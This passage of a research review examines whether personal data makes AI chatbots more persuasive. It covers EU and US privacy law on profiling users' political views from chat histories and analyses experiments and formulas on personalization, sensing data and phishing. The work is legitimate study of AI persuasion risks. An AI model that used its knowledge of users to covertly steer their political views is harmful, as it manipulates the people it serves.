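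The university has to justify the amount of data it collects. Taking a full year of conversations is easy to justify if the study tests whether they are more useful to an AI than nine survey answers. The passages about Claire's brother are a bigger difficulty, because his views on immigration are special-category data about him and she can't consent on his behalf. The university could remove those passages, or rely on the research exception if national law provides for it. It might not have to inform him if finding him would take disproportionate effort.

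Claire's click on the terms of service isn't enough, because the GDPR requires a request for consent to be clearly distinguishable from other matters. Anyone judging whether she consented freely must also consider whether the provider made its service conditional on her consent to data use that the service didn't require. But a provider could ask separately whether it may use her political views to tailor its answers, and many users might agree.

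The GDPR does not reserve research for universities, so calling its persuasion tests research might help the provider reuse old conversations. But if the same processing also serves a commercial purpose, Article 89's exemptions from people's rights cover only the research. Once the assistant starts steering Claire towards a candidate, whether for a client or on the company's own initiative, this is probably political advertising, and her consent is no longer enough. Slanted answers on a moral question that is not before voters or lawmakers could fall outside the definition of political advertising.

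The campaign can't target Claire with a history it bought from the provider. Even if she uploads the history to the party's own chatbot and ticks every consent box, the party can't use her thyroid condition or her political views to profile her for its advertising. It could perhaps use her rent arrears, since debt is not a special category of data, unless the arrears and her other details together revealed her politics. EU law therefore protects her political views more firmly than her debts, even though the debts may make her easier to exploit.

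### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Federal privacy laws cover particular kinds of data, such as medical records that doctors and insurers hold, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their data. Some states have broader laws. California's main privacy law applies to businesses, so it generally doesn't cover political campaigns.

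If Claire lived in a state without a general privacy law, the provider's own privacy policy might be the main limit on what it did with her conversations. A campaign could buy data about her and infer her politics without asking her. American campaigns already work from voter files, which in many states include party registration. A university researcher who wanted to infer her politics from her chats would normally need ethics approval and her consent.

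The assumption that researchers face tighter limits than deployers is therefore much more accurate in the United States than in Europe. Even in the United States, the difference comes mainly from research ethics rules, since data-protection law there places few requirements on either group.

### Who is "unconstrained"?

Whether experiments underestimate the effect of personalization in real use depends on who runs the system. A campaign that obeys EU law may use less information about voters' politics than many experiments have given their chatbots, so the experiments could even overstate what the campaign would gain from personalization.

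One candidate is a lawbreaker, such as a foreign influence operation that ignores European law. The difference between experiments and real use may be large in this case, because universities usually have to clear their plans in advance, while regulators tend to catch an illegal campaign afterwards, if at all. But the operation might have only leaked or scraped records, and is unlikely to have a year of someone's conversations or a chatbot that the person already trusts.

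An actor under looser law, such as an American campaign, can use data that a European one can't. It may know a voter's party, address and shopping habits, which is a broader profile than most experiments use, though not necessarily a more intimate one.

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual's purely personal activity, so it probably does not cover a man who gives a chatbot his sister's messages and asks how to change her vote. He may know her weaknesses better than any company does, but he can reach only the people he knows.

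An AI provider whose users have agreed to its terms has more of these advantages than anyone else. It holds their intimate conversations, and they return voluntarily. In the EU, it would need separate explicit consent to use their political views, and it couldn't use them for political advertising at all. In much of the United States, its terms of service might be enough, and it could test what persuades its users without asking an outside review board.

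## What experiments with simple profiles have found

Most experiments on personalized AI persuasion use the two lowest levels of profile depth, a person's stated attitude and basic demographics. The most striking result is an 81% increase in the odds of agreement with a personalized AI compared with human debaters, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of personalization.

### Debates against GPT-4

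In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans hold ten-minute online debates on 30 topics, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely" to make its arguments more convincing. They randomly assigned the side each participant had to argue. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

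The researchers compared each version with debates between two people who knew nothing about each other. The ranges below are 95% intervals, which cover the values reasonably compatible with the data.

- GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of higher agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (26.0% to 160.7%).
- GPT-4 without them raised the odds by 21.9% (−16.2% to 77.3%).
- Human debaters with the six facts lowered the odds by 15.7% (−42.2% to 23.0%).

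Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 shows the effect of personalization. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives 1.487, so the odds were about 49% higher with the six facts than without them.

The original article called this difference statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. (A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if personalization had no effect.) In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that they had made a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%. They now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an extra advantage. With only 150 debates per version, the data are compatible with anything from no gain to more than double the odds.

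An increase in odds also sounds larger than the change in the number of people persuaded. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human end up above some level of agreement, so the odds are 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, or 44% of people. GPT-4 without the personal information would reach 34%. In this example, most of the increase from 30% to 44% comes from the personal information, but that part of the result is uncertain.

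The article's other well-known figure is that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644. The same conversion gives about 60% for personalized against unpersonalized GPT-4.

Later papers sometimes omit the baseline. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, for example, presents the 81.2% as what GPT-4 achieved when it had personal information, without mentioning that this figure is relative to human debaters. The 2024 working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, which appeared before the last 40 debates, reports 81.7% with 820 participants, also relative to human debaters.

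If the six facts did help, it is unclear how. The two versions of GPT-4 wrote in a very similar style, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that the personalized one raised different issues. That would fit the earlier example in which an AI uses a profile to choose between arguments A and B.

### A group that gets no personalization

Researchers can also overestimate the effect of personalization if every participant receives it. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues (2025). In three of them, the chatbot tailored its answers to political preferences participants had provided. When Lin and colleagues analysed the conversations afterwards, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. The fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalize, and they found no significant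 difference between the groups.

One possible explanation is that a chatbot personalizes more when someone gives long, thoughtful answers, and that people who give such answers are easier to persuade anyway. Whatever the reason, the fourth experiment is better evidence because it chose at random who got personalized answers, rather than letting that depend on the conversation.

### Single messages from GPT-4

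Two teams tested personalization with short written messages. Both used GPT-4, so their results are now mainly of historical interest, but their designs show what personalizing with a few demographic facts can and can't achieve.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, recruited 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words, each on digital privacy, sanctions against China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Most participants got a message tailored to one, three, five, seven or nine of their own attributes, drawn from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others got a generic message, a message tailored to attributes they did not have, or no message.

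Averaged over the four issues, the generic message moved people by 6.20 points and the correctly personalized message by 4.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23). But personalization clearly did worse on two of the issues. For sanctions against China, the generic message moved people by 11.94 points and the personalized one by 7.29, and for NATO the figures were 8.37 and 5.62. On digital privacy, the personalized message did better, with 8.02 points against 6.37, but this difference was not significant. No message worked on renewable energy, which most participants already supported.

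Using more attributes did not clearly help either. Each additional attribute added an estimated 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and messages based on nine attributes did not do significantly better than those based on one.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument for a policy may work best for most people. Another possible explanation they give is that GPT-4 wrote for a stereotype. Given a profile of a religious Republican aged 60, it may produce an argument for the typical person of that description, which could put off someone who isn't typical.

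*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's stated view. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to eleven items such as their income, marital status, party and ideology, and others had a six-turn conversation with the model. Every approach persuaded people, typically moving them by 2.5 to 4 points, except a gentle style of interview about immigration. The tailored message was not clearly more persuasive than the generic one.

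Only the comparison between the two kinds of single message tests personalization in these experiments, because GPT-4 had the participant's background in all the persuasive conversations. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so a very large gain from personalization is unlikely. But the whole persuasive effect was around 3 points, so personalization could have increased it by a third without the researchers noticing.

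Argyle and colleagues cite an early version of the GPT-4 debate experiment as evidence that other researchers had found significant benefits from customized messages. After the correction, the experiment no longer supports that claim.

### Three kinds of personalization on 707 issues

Teeny and Matz warned against concluding that AI personalization doesn't work. Hackenburg and Margetts had never drawn that conclusion, and in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they agreed with the warning and said they expected later experiments to find an advantage for personalization. Hackenburg and Margetts then joined the team that found one in a much larger UK study.

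For that study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three rounds of experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 language models and 707 political issues. The rounds had 76,977 participants in total, but this counts some people more than once, and 42,357 different people took part. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomized whether the AI used information about the participant and which of eight persuasion strategies it followed, so we can compare the value of a profile with that of a strategy in the same experiments.

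The researchers personalized the AI in three ways:

- They added the participant's starting score on the issue, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the AI's instructions.
- They trained some models further on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. Around half of the training examples came with personal information, which now also included the nine survey items, from age and party to trust in AI.
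- They trained a separate scoring model to predict which reply would be most persuasive. At each turn, the AI drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. In the personalized version, the scoring model took the participant's information into account.

Before this study, researchers had mostly just put a few facts about a person into a model's instructions, as in the GPT-4 experiments. If personalization had failed there only because general-purpose models can't use a profile well, training should have helped.

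Across all methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, making the AI about 5% more persuasive. The study was large enough to show that the gain was real but small.

The 0.43 is an average of eleven estimates for different combinations of study, model type and training. The estimates range from −0.20 to 0.94 points, although some are uncertain enough that the true value could be above 1 point. The interval for the highest estimate runs from 0.06 to 1.81.

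The average gives more weight to more precise estimates:

average = Σ(dᵢ / sᵢ²) / Σ(1 / sᵢ²),

where dᵢ is an estimated personalization effect and sᵢ is its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. If we work out the weights from the published estimates, nearly half of the total falls on the first study. There, the AI knew only the person's starting score and explanation, which is the lowest level of profile depth. The figure of 0.43 is therefore less of a test of demographic profiles than it seems.

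With the same weighting, the first study alone gives a personalization effect of about 0.36 points, and the two later studies give 0.49. Chance could easily produce a difference this size. The studies also used different models and methods, so we can't attribute the difference to the nine extra items, but we see no sign that those items had a large effect.

The written explanations may have added little because even an AI without a profile learns people's reasons as they talk.

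How the AI used the information may have mattered more. For open-source models, personalization added 0.89 and 0.94 points when the scoring model chose the replies, but 0.02 points when the researchers only trained the AI on persuasive conversations. A profile might be more useful for choosing among finished replies than for writing them. But with commercial models, the gains from personalized scoring were 0.78 and 0.35 points, and neither was statistically significant.

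Other changes had much larger effects. Telling the AI to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive (1.84 to 2.75) than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. That is more than five times the gain from personalization, and the instruction requires no information about anyone. Two versions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, differed by 3.50 points in persuasiveness, even though they were probably the same size and differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage.

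Two of the eight strategies also asked the AI to adapt to the listener, using what it learned in the conversation. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's moral values, was 0.78 points less persuasive than the basic instruction. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing, was 1.53 points less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these methods may work better for human persuaders, since people may see an AI as less empathetic. Still, the results make it harder to argue that the AI would have gained a lot from tailoring if it had tried harder.

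Hackenburg and colleagues think the small gain fits theories in which responses vary little. Their results can't show whether more intimate information would reveal more variation.

### When personalization backfires

A profile can also make an AI less persuasive, most obviously when the profile is wrong. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to the wrong attributes had a persuasive effect of 3.12 points, half that of the generic message, a significant difference (P = 0.016).

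*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, in which participants read six short social media posts for charities and could give away some or all of a 10-cent bonus. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader, or tailored to a different sort of person, so a young, left-wing, non-religious woman might see a post meant for an older, right-wing, religious man. Human writers wrote half of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the rest.

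The wrongly personalized posts did worst in the first experiment, and correct personalization improved results in the second. GPT-4.5's posts also raised slightly more money than the human ones in both experiments. Giving away a few cents is very different from changing one's mind about immigration, but the study measured what people did with their money and not only what they said they believed.

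If wrong profiles do more harm than correct ones do good, personalization pays only when the data are reliable. As a rough illustration, suppose a correct profile adds 0.43 points, as in the study of 707 issues, and a wrong one costs 3.08 points, as in the GPT-4 message experiment. If p is the share of profiles that are correct, the gains and losses cancel out when

p × 0.43 = (1 − p) × 3.08,

which gives p = 0.88. With more than about one wrong profile in eight, a persuader would do better to ignore them all. The two numbers come from very different experiments, and a profile with a single mistake would probably do less damage than one in which every attribute is wrong. But a company that infers people's traits from their browsing could easily make this many mistakes.

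Correct information can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people to decide whether the fictional city of Harborview should set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Experts recommended doing so. An AI assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued against the experts' view, and participants could revise their decision.

For some participants, the assistant said it would explain its points through their job, field of study or hobbies, then used analogies and terms from that area. Some participants also got a warm assistant that praised their questions and used emojis. The neutral assistant that ignored participants' backgrounds was the most persuasive. Adding either background or warmth alone reduced persuasion. Adding both restored it, but the combination did no better than the neutral assistant.

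Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how much people's confidence in the experts changed, but people's decisions followed a different pattern. Most of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they got, and neither background nor warmth made a detectable difference.

This experiment tested one narrow kind of personalization. The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone, so it could explain an argument with an analogy about football or accounting but couldn't choose a better argument for the person. It also mentioned the participant's background openly, whereas the AI in both GPT-4 message experiments had instructions not to. Explaining a flood barrier in terms of someone's hobby may have seemed forced, and an AI that used the same information more discreetly might have done better.

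### Why the profiles were simple

According to the first premise, ethics and data-protection rules are what keep profiles shallow. The researchers' own explanations give that premise little support.

Hackenburg and Margetts chose their ten attributes because earlier research had used them and because campaigns can find them in voter databases. Argyle and colleagues used only a specific set of demographic and political traits so they could test those traits while controlling the rest of the exchange. They acknowledge that some "difficult-to-obtain background information" might be more persuasive, but don't say that an ethics board would have stopped them from using it.

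Caffier and colleagues sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Human writers had to produce two posts for each group and each of six charities, so one more yes-or-no trait would have doubled the number of groups to 48 and also doubled the number of posts.

Yazan and colleagues invented a city so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. They asked about work and hobbies because it is easy to build explanations around them. Both reasons were methodological, and the invented city did not protect anyone's real beliefs from manipulation.

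Salvi and colleagues don't explain why they stopped at six facts. They stress how little information GPT-4 had and say that personality traits or moral values would probably have made it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the nine items they used in their study of 707 issues, but give no ethical reason for not using more. Review bodies at the Oxford Internet Institute, the UK AI Security Institute and MIT approved that study, which involved real political beliefs and models trained specifically to persuade.

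Hackenburg and Margetts published their data but, out of concern about misuse, decided to share the code for their targeting tool only case by case. That limits what other people can do with the tool, but it did not make the experiment's profiles any simpler.

Demographic questions are cheap, quick and familiar, which is enough to explain most of these designs. Researchers may also avoid intimate data because they expect an ethics board to object, without saying so in their papers.

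The table gives the effect of adding personal information to an AI, leaving out comparisons with human persuaders.

| Experiment | Information the AI used | Participants' own beliefs? | Effect of personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts, including political affiliation | Yes, but chance decided which side they argued | Odds of higher agreement up 49%, not significant (−3% to +128%) |
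| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine of ten demographic and political attributes | Yes | −1.4 points, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Eleven demographic and political items | Yes | No clear difference |
| Lin and colleagues | Stated political preferences | Yes | No significant difference |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Starting attitude and explanation, with nine further items in some conditions | Yes | +0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) |
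| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics and religiosity | Measured donations, not beliefs | A gain from correct profiles in one experiment, a penalty for wrong ones in the other |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or field of study, and hobbies | No, the city was fictional | Less persuasion with a neutral tone |

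## Whether richer personal data would persuade more

The second premise is that an AI would persuade more if it knew more about people than their age, party and starting opinion. An example in *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) makes this plausible. Two people find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, and the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might change the first person's mind, but the second needs to hear that someone else will do the work.

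A survey would record the same attitude for both, while an assistant that had read their messages might detect the difference. But a chatbot with no profile could ask what went wrong on the last trip.

### The limit on what a profile can add

Suppose an AI has K different messages and can send one to each person. Let s be the standard deviation of a message's effect across people. If a message moves people by 8 points on average and s is 2, it moves about two-thirds of them by between 6 and 10 points. The AI uses a profile of each person to predict how well each message would work on them, and r is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects. It ranges from 0 for a useless profile to 1 for a perfect one.

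The gain from choosing messages this way follows in three steps:

1. The AI picks the message with the highest prediction. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the highest of K predictions is on average m(K) standard deviations above the mean, where m(K) is the expected maximum of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight messages, m(K) is 1.42.
2. The predictions are imperfect, so the chosen message is usually less good than it looks. For each standard deviation by which the prediction exceeds the mean, the true effect exceeds its own mean by only r standard deviations.
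3. One standard deviation of the true effect is s points.

Multiplying these together gives

gain = s × r × m(K).

The table applies this to eight messages in two invented cases.

| | s | r | Gain with this profile | Gain with a perfect profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People respond alike, and the profile predicts the differences well | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 points | 0.7 points |
| People respond differently, and the profile predicts the differences badly | 2 | 0.15 | 0.43 points | 2.8 points |

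Both cases match the average gain of 0.43 points in the study of 707 issues. A perfect profile multiplies the gain by 1/r, which is 1.7 in one case and 6.7 in the other. An experiment that measures only the gain can't distinguish between them, so the small measured effect doesn't show what deeper data would add.

The formula depends on some strong assumptions. One is that the messages are independent, so that knowing one message works well on someone doesn't help predict how well the others will work. In reality, some people are easier to persuade with any message, and this variation is useless for personalization. If the effects of any two messages have a correlation of ρ across people, the gain from a perfect profile is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

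The messages also have to be equally persuasive on average. If one message works best for nearly everyone, a generic AI will use it on everyone, and personalization will add less.

Finally, the effects have to follow a bell curve, which rules out a message that has little effect on most people but a very large effect on a few. If an AI could find the one person in a hundred whom a particular message would move by an extra 43 points, the average gain would again be only 0.43 points.

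A language model can write any number of messages, but writing more of them is a poor substitute for good predictions. m(K) is 1.42 for 8 messages, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so writing 125 times as many messages only a little more than doubles the gain. Better models might raise r without any new data. Hackenburg and Margetts had this sort of improvement in mind when they called their null result a possible "lower bound", since they had tested one model with one way of prompting it.

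### How much people's responses differ

Researchers can't measure s by trying every message on the same person, because each message affects how the person responds to the next. They could instead compare the spread of attitudes between people who received a message and a control group. If the message affects people differently, attitudes should vary slightly more among those who received it. But suppose attitudes in the control group have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that a message's effect on someone is unrelated to their starting attitude. With s = 0.5, the standard deviation among people who got the message would be √(20² + 0.5²) = 20.006, and with s = 2 it would be √(20² + 2²) = 20.1. Even the larger increase would take more than 300,000 people per group to detect reliably.

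A more practical method is to test whether targeting makes messages more persuasive. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) did this with video ads, in experiments described in MIT News' *Study*. They first showed more than 23,000 people either basic information about a policy or one of many ads about it. The policies were the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and universal basic income. A machine-learning model then used the results to work out which ads suited which people. More than 5,000 new participants then saw the ad that had done best overall, a random ad, an ad the model had picked for them, or only the basic information.

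Choosing ads by one attribute, such as party, could make them 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best ad. Using up to four attributes, including ideology, age and moral values, added nothing.

A 70% advantage would be impossible if everyone responded alike, so responses must have varied. However, one fact about each person was enough to achieve all of the gain the researchers could find. The advantage differed greatly between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common type of campaign. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes the researchers' conclusion that targeting may not require "vast amounts of personal data".

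Targeting did much better here than in the chatbot experiments, where personalization made the AI only about 5% more persuasive. One possible reason is that an ad can't adapt to the viewer, while even a generic chatbot responds to what people tell it. Another is that the model that picked the ads had learned from thousands of people's reactions to those same ads, while most of the chatbots got a few facts about a person and had to guess which arguments would suit them. Records of how people have responded before may therefore raise r more than intimate facts do.

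Other evidence suggests that s is small. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) writes in *Does Microtargeting Work?* that political science research consistently finds that political advertisements have "small and uniform effects". Hackenburg and colleagues thought their result of 0.43 points was consistent with this.

But researchers usually establish uniformity by comparing groups they can identify, such as Democrats and Republicans or the young and the old. The two reluctant campers could belong to all the same groups. If they respond differently to an argument because of something no survey asked about, comparing the groups won't reveal the difference. The findings are therefore good evidence that more demographic data would add little to persuasion, but weaker evidence about whether private messages would.

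### Ratings of tailored messages

Some experiments go beyond demographics and tailor messages to psychological traits. In early work by Matz and colleagues (2024), which Akbulut and colleagues review, ChatGPT wrote messages for people with particular personalities or political values. In one experiment, people compared an iPhone ad for extraverts with one for introverts. Participants tended to find messages that matched their traits more persuasive, and the messages also affected how much they were willing to pay or donate.

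In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon and colleagues matched political ads to personality and found an advantage in four studies, although they call the effects "rather small". They estimated that, out of every 100,000 people, a perfectly matched ad would persuade 2,490 more than an ad with a typical mismatch and 11,405 more than the worst possible match. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that the advantage persisted despite pop-up warnings.

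Participants rated how persuasive an ad seemed on a five-point scale, and the estimate counts people as "persuaded" if their simulated rating crosses the midpoint. Someone can find an ad persuasive because they already agree with it, so a large number does not necessarily mean that many people changed their minds. Noels and colleagues treat such ratings as a proxy, separate from actual changes in attitude or behaviour.

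Comparing a well-matched ad with a badly matched one can also overstate the benefit of personalization. An ad written for the wrong sort of person can do worse than a neutral one, so part of the difference may come from the mismatch.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested profile depth more directly by having 180 working Americans rate how convincing simulated phishing emails were, from 0 to 100. Each email used one of four levels of workplace context, from the employer alone to a colleague and a shared project. The average rating rose from 56.6 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest, about 2.4 points per level (1.3 to 3.5). When participants explained their ratings, they cited personal details as a reason to believe an email about twice as often as a reason to doubt it. These doubts often arose because a detail was wrong or vague.

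Richer personal data clearly helped in this case, but there is reason to expect it to help less in politics. A colleague's name makes an email more convincing because it is evidence that the sender belongs to the workplace, but it would not strengthen an argument for a higher minimum wage.

Participants also knew that every email was fake. The researchers chose this design because a realistic test would have meant sending highly personalized deceptive emails to real workplaces, which could have put participants, their colleagues and their employers at risk. The first premise holds here, since an ethical concern determined what the researchers could measure. It is less clear whether the result is too low, because people in a busy office might be easier to fool or might delete the email without reading it.

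### Data and instructions that change together

Of the studies that measured attitude change, the virtual-reality experiment by Wei and colleagues used the most intimate data. Each of the 24 participants had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo on everyday topics such as education and social media, and the chatbot received heart rate and pupil readings in half of the conversations. With an ethics committee's approval, the researchers kept the sensing secret until halfway through, and they debriefed participants at the end.

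When the chatbot had the sensing data, participants moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without. The 0.57-point difference would be 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, more than twenty times the gain from simple profiles.

The true effect is probably much smaller. With an interval this wide, an estimate must reach about half a scale point, or 8 points out of 100, to be statistically significant. If sensing added 2 points out of 100, any significant gain found in a study of this size would be at least four times the true effect.

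The design also makes it hard to attribute the gain to the data. With sensing on, the chatbot received both the readings and extra instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply. The researchers removed both when they turned sensing off.

In a preliminary test, giving the chatbot both the readings and instructions to use them changed what it wrote. Judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 comparisons when it had both, in 38 when it had only the instructions, and in 7 when it had only the readings. This doesn't show that the chatbot identified anyone's emotions correctly.

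The chatbot was also more assertive with sensing on. About 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, and the conversations were slightly shorter. If people were persuaded more because the chatbot asked fewer questions, any chatbot could achieve the same gain without a sensor. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions the same but giving the chatbot another person's heart rate.

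Before the third conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot could read these signals. Until then, people had rated it 1.42 points more persuasive with sensing than without, on a seven-point scale. Afterwards, the difference was 0.33 points, which could easily be due to chance. However, disclosure always came at the halfway point, so people may have rated the chatbot lower because they had been arguing with it for longer. Disclosure did not clearly reduce how much attitudes changed. One participant knew about the sensing but said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

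Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected much more information about each person in their five-day study of relationship advice. Participants rated both personalized chatbots as clearly more personalized than the generic one, but felt no closer to them. In a task at the end, they were also no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from an AI. People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations were slightly more likely to accept plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made.

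After the first session, people with personalized chatbots were less inclined to follow the advice than people with a generic one, by 0.41 standard deviations for the chatbot with survey data and 0.35 for the one with a memory. The memory was empty on the first day, so that chatbot differed from the generic one only in its instructions on how to personalize. Those instructions probably explain the 0.35 gap, and they may explain much of the 0.41 gap too. Interest in following the advice then rose in all groups, fastest among people whose chatbot had the survey data.

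Akbulut and colleagues planned their study to detect differences of 0.30 standard deviations. For an attitude with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be 6 points, or fourteen times the gain from simple profiles. The null results are therefore consistent with deeper data being several times as useful as demographics. The chatbots also weren't arguing for a position, so the study doesn't show how the same data would work in a political argument.

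In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so the researchers changed its instructions in every group to prevent this. Nobody knows whether the escalation would have made people follow more advice. If it is one way intimate information gives an AI influence, the main study could not have detected it.

### Simulated participants

Researchers could avoid most of these restrictions by having language models play the participants. For example, they could test messages on a simulated widow without exploiting a real person's grief or invading her privacy. But it is hard to know whether a simulated widow responds as a real one would.

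In Han, Du and colleagues' *Ψ-Bench* (2026), ten leading models tried to influence simulated people in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests, and another language model judged the conversations. In a further test, the researchers gave the persuading model the simulated person's full profile, and its scores for persuasive effect rose by 18% on average.

This result is partly circular. The profile the persuader reads is the same text that defines the simulated person's behavior, so it contains nearly everything there is to know about them. In the formula, r is therefore far higher than it could be for a real person, whose reasons no document fully records. Giving the persuader an inaccurate profile also made little difference with simulated people, whereas in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment with real people, messages based on wrong attributes were only half as persuasive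 as generic ones.

Han and colleagues compared five people with their simulated doubles. The people had 50 conversations with the same persuading model, and the doubles debated the same topics. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.45 to 0.50, which is encouraging for such a simple method but far from good enough to detect a gain of half a point. The researchers also trained a model to infer a person's profile during the conversation, and this improved persuasion when the real profile was hidden. If that works on humans too, a chatbot may be able to learn much of what it needs to persuade someone by talking to them.

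Results also depend heavily on the model that plays the simulated person. Zhuang and colleagues wrote detailed life histories for 1,000 simulated people, including the experiences behind their opinions. A persuader with no special strategy convinced 25% of them when GPT-5 nano played them, 20% when a DeepSeek model did, and 5% when a Qwen model did. With an older collection of simpler characters, the same approach succeeded 65% to 80% of the time. The characters don't account for all of these differences, because the model that played each person also judged whether the persuasion had worked, and the new test defined success strictly. But this method can't show whether a deeper profile adds 0.4 points or 2, because its results range from 5% to 80% depending on the setup.

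*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans* (Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) reports the same experiment on real and simulated people. Participants either read a statement about climate change and plastic, talked to a generic chatbot, or talked to one that asked about their age, hobbies and location and tailored its arguments. The study had 1,129 real Americans in its final analysis, an equal number of simulated people based on their answers, and 1,200 entirely invented ones.

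On a scale converted to 0–100, intentions to behave more sustainably rose by about 19 points among the invented people, 11 among the simulated Americans, and less than one among the real Americans. The tailored chatbot did not reliably beat the generic one with real people, although it seemed to have a small advantage when it asked them to imagine their future selves. On sustainable consumption, only the generic chatbot had a significant effect.

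Doudkin and colleagues first tested their ideas on 15,000 simulated people, and the results encouraged them to build a chatbot that collected and remembered personal details. The benefit seen in the simulations didn't appear with real people. One possible reason is that the tailored chatbot spent the first two of its five rounds asking questions, which left less time for persuasion.

The simulations sometimes misjudged which strategies worked best, as well as how well they worked. For self-reported behaviour, the strategies that changed simulated participants the most tended to change real people the least, though there were only four strategies to compare. Dividing every simulated effect by the same number would not correct the ranking. Simulated participants may help researchers find faults in a chatbot before people use it, but they are not a substitute for real people in measuring how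 much a profile adds.

### How many people an experiment needs

A direct test would compare a chatbot that has an intimate profile with the same chatbot without it. If changes in attitude have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a gain of 0.43 points takes about 34,000 people per group by the sample-size formula given earlier, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 1,600. Showing that an intimate profile persuades more than a simple one takes a larger sample than showing that it persuades more than no profile. If the intimate profile adds 2 points and the simple one adds 0.43, detecting the difference of 1.57 points takes about 2,500 people per group.

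Studies with rich data have been much smaller than this. The five-day study had around 330 people per group, and the sensing study had 24 people in total.

Researchers could recruit fewer people by having each person discuss several unrelated issues. For example, a university could afford a study in which 320 volunteers share their messages and each have ten conversations, with the AI using the messages in a random half of the conversations. That would give 1,600 conversations of each kind, enough to detect a gain of about 2 points if the conversations don't influence each other much.

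A large gain in such an experiment would show that the simple profiles lacked important information. A null result would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that people respond to arguments in similar ways or that the AI still couldn't work out from a year of messages which argument would suit each person.

### Whether more information can hurt

One could argue that these experiments are unnecessary, because an AI with a deep profile can always ignore the extra detail and so should never do worse than an AI with a shallow one. The results for simple profiles would then be a lower bound on what richer data could achieve.

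For an ideal reasoner, this is correct. Free information can't lower the expected result of someone who knows exactly how much weight to give it. But a language model that receives a fact about someone may use it whether or not it helps. Suppose one argument moves people by 12 points on average and seven others move them by 7, and that individual differences are negligible. A generic AI that uses the best argument on everyone gets 12 points. If an AI has a useless profile but trusts it, and so in effect picks at random, it gets

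(12 + 7 × 7) / 8 = 7.6 points.

Even if every fact in the profile is true, the AI loses more than a third of its persuasive effect because it replaces a good general argument with one that only seems to fit.

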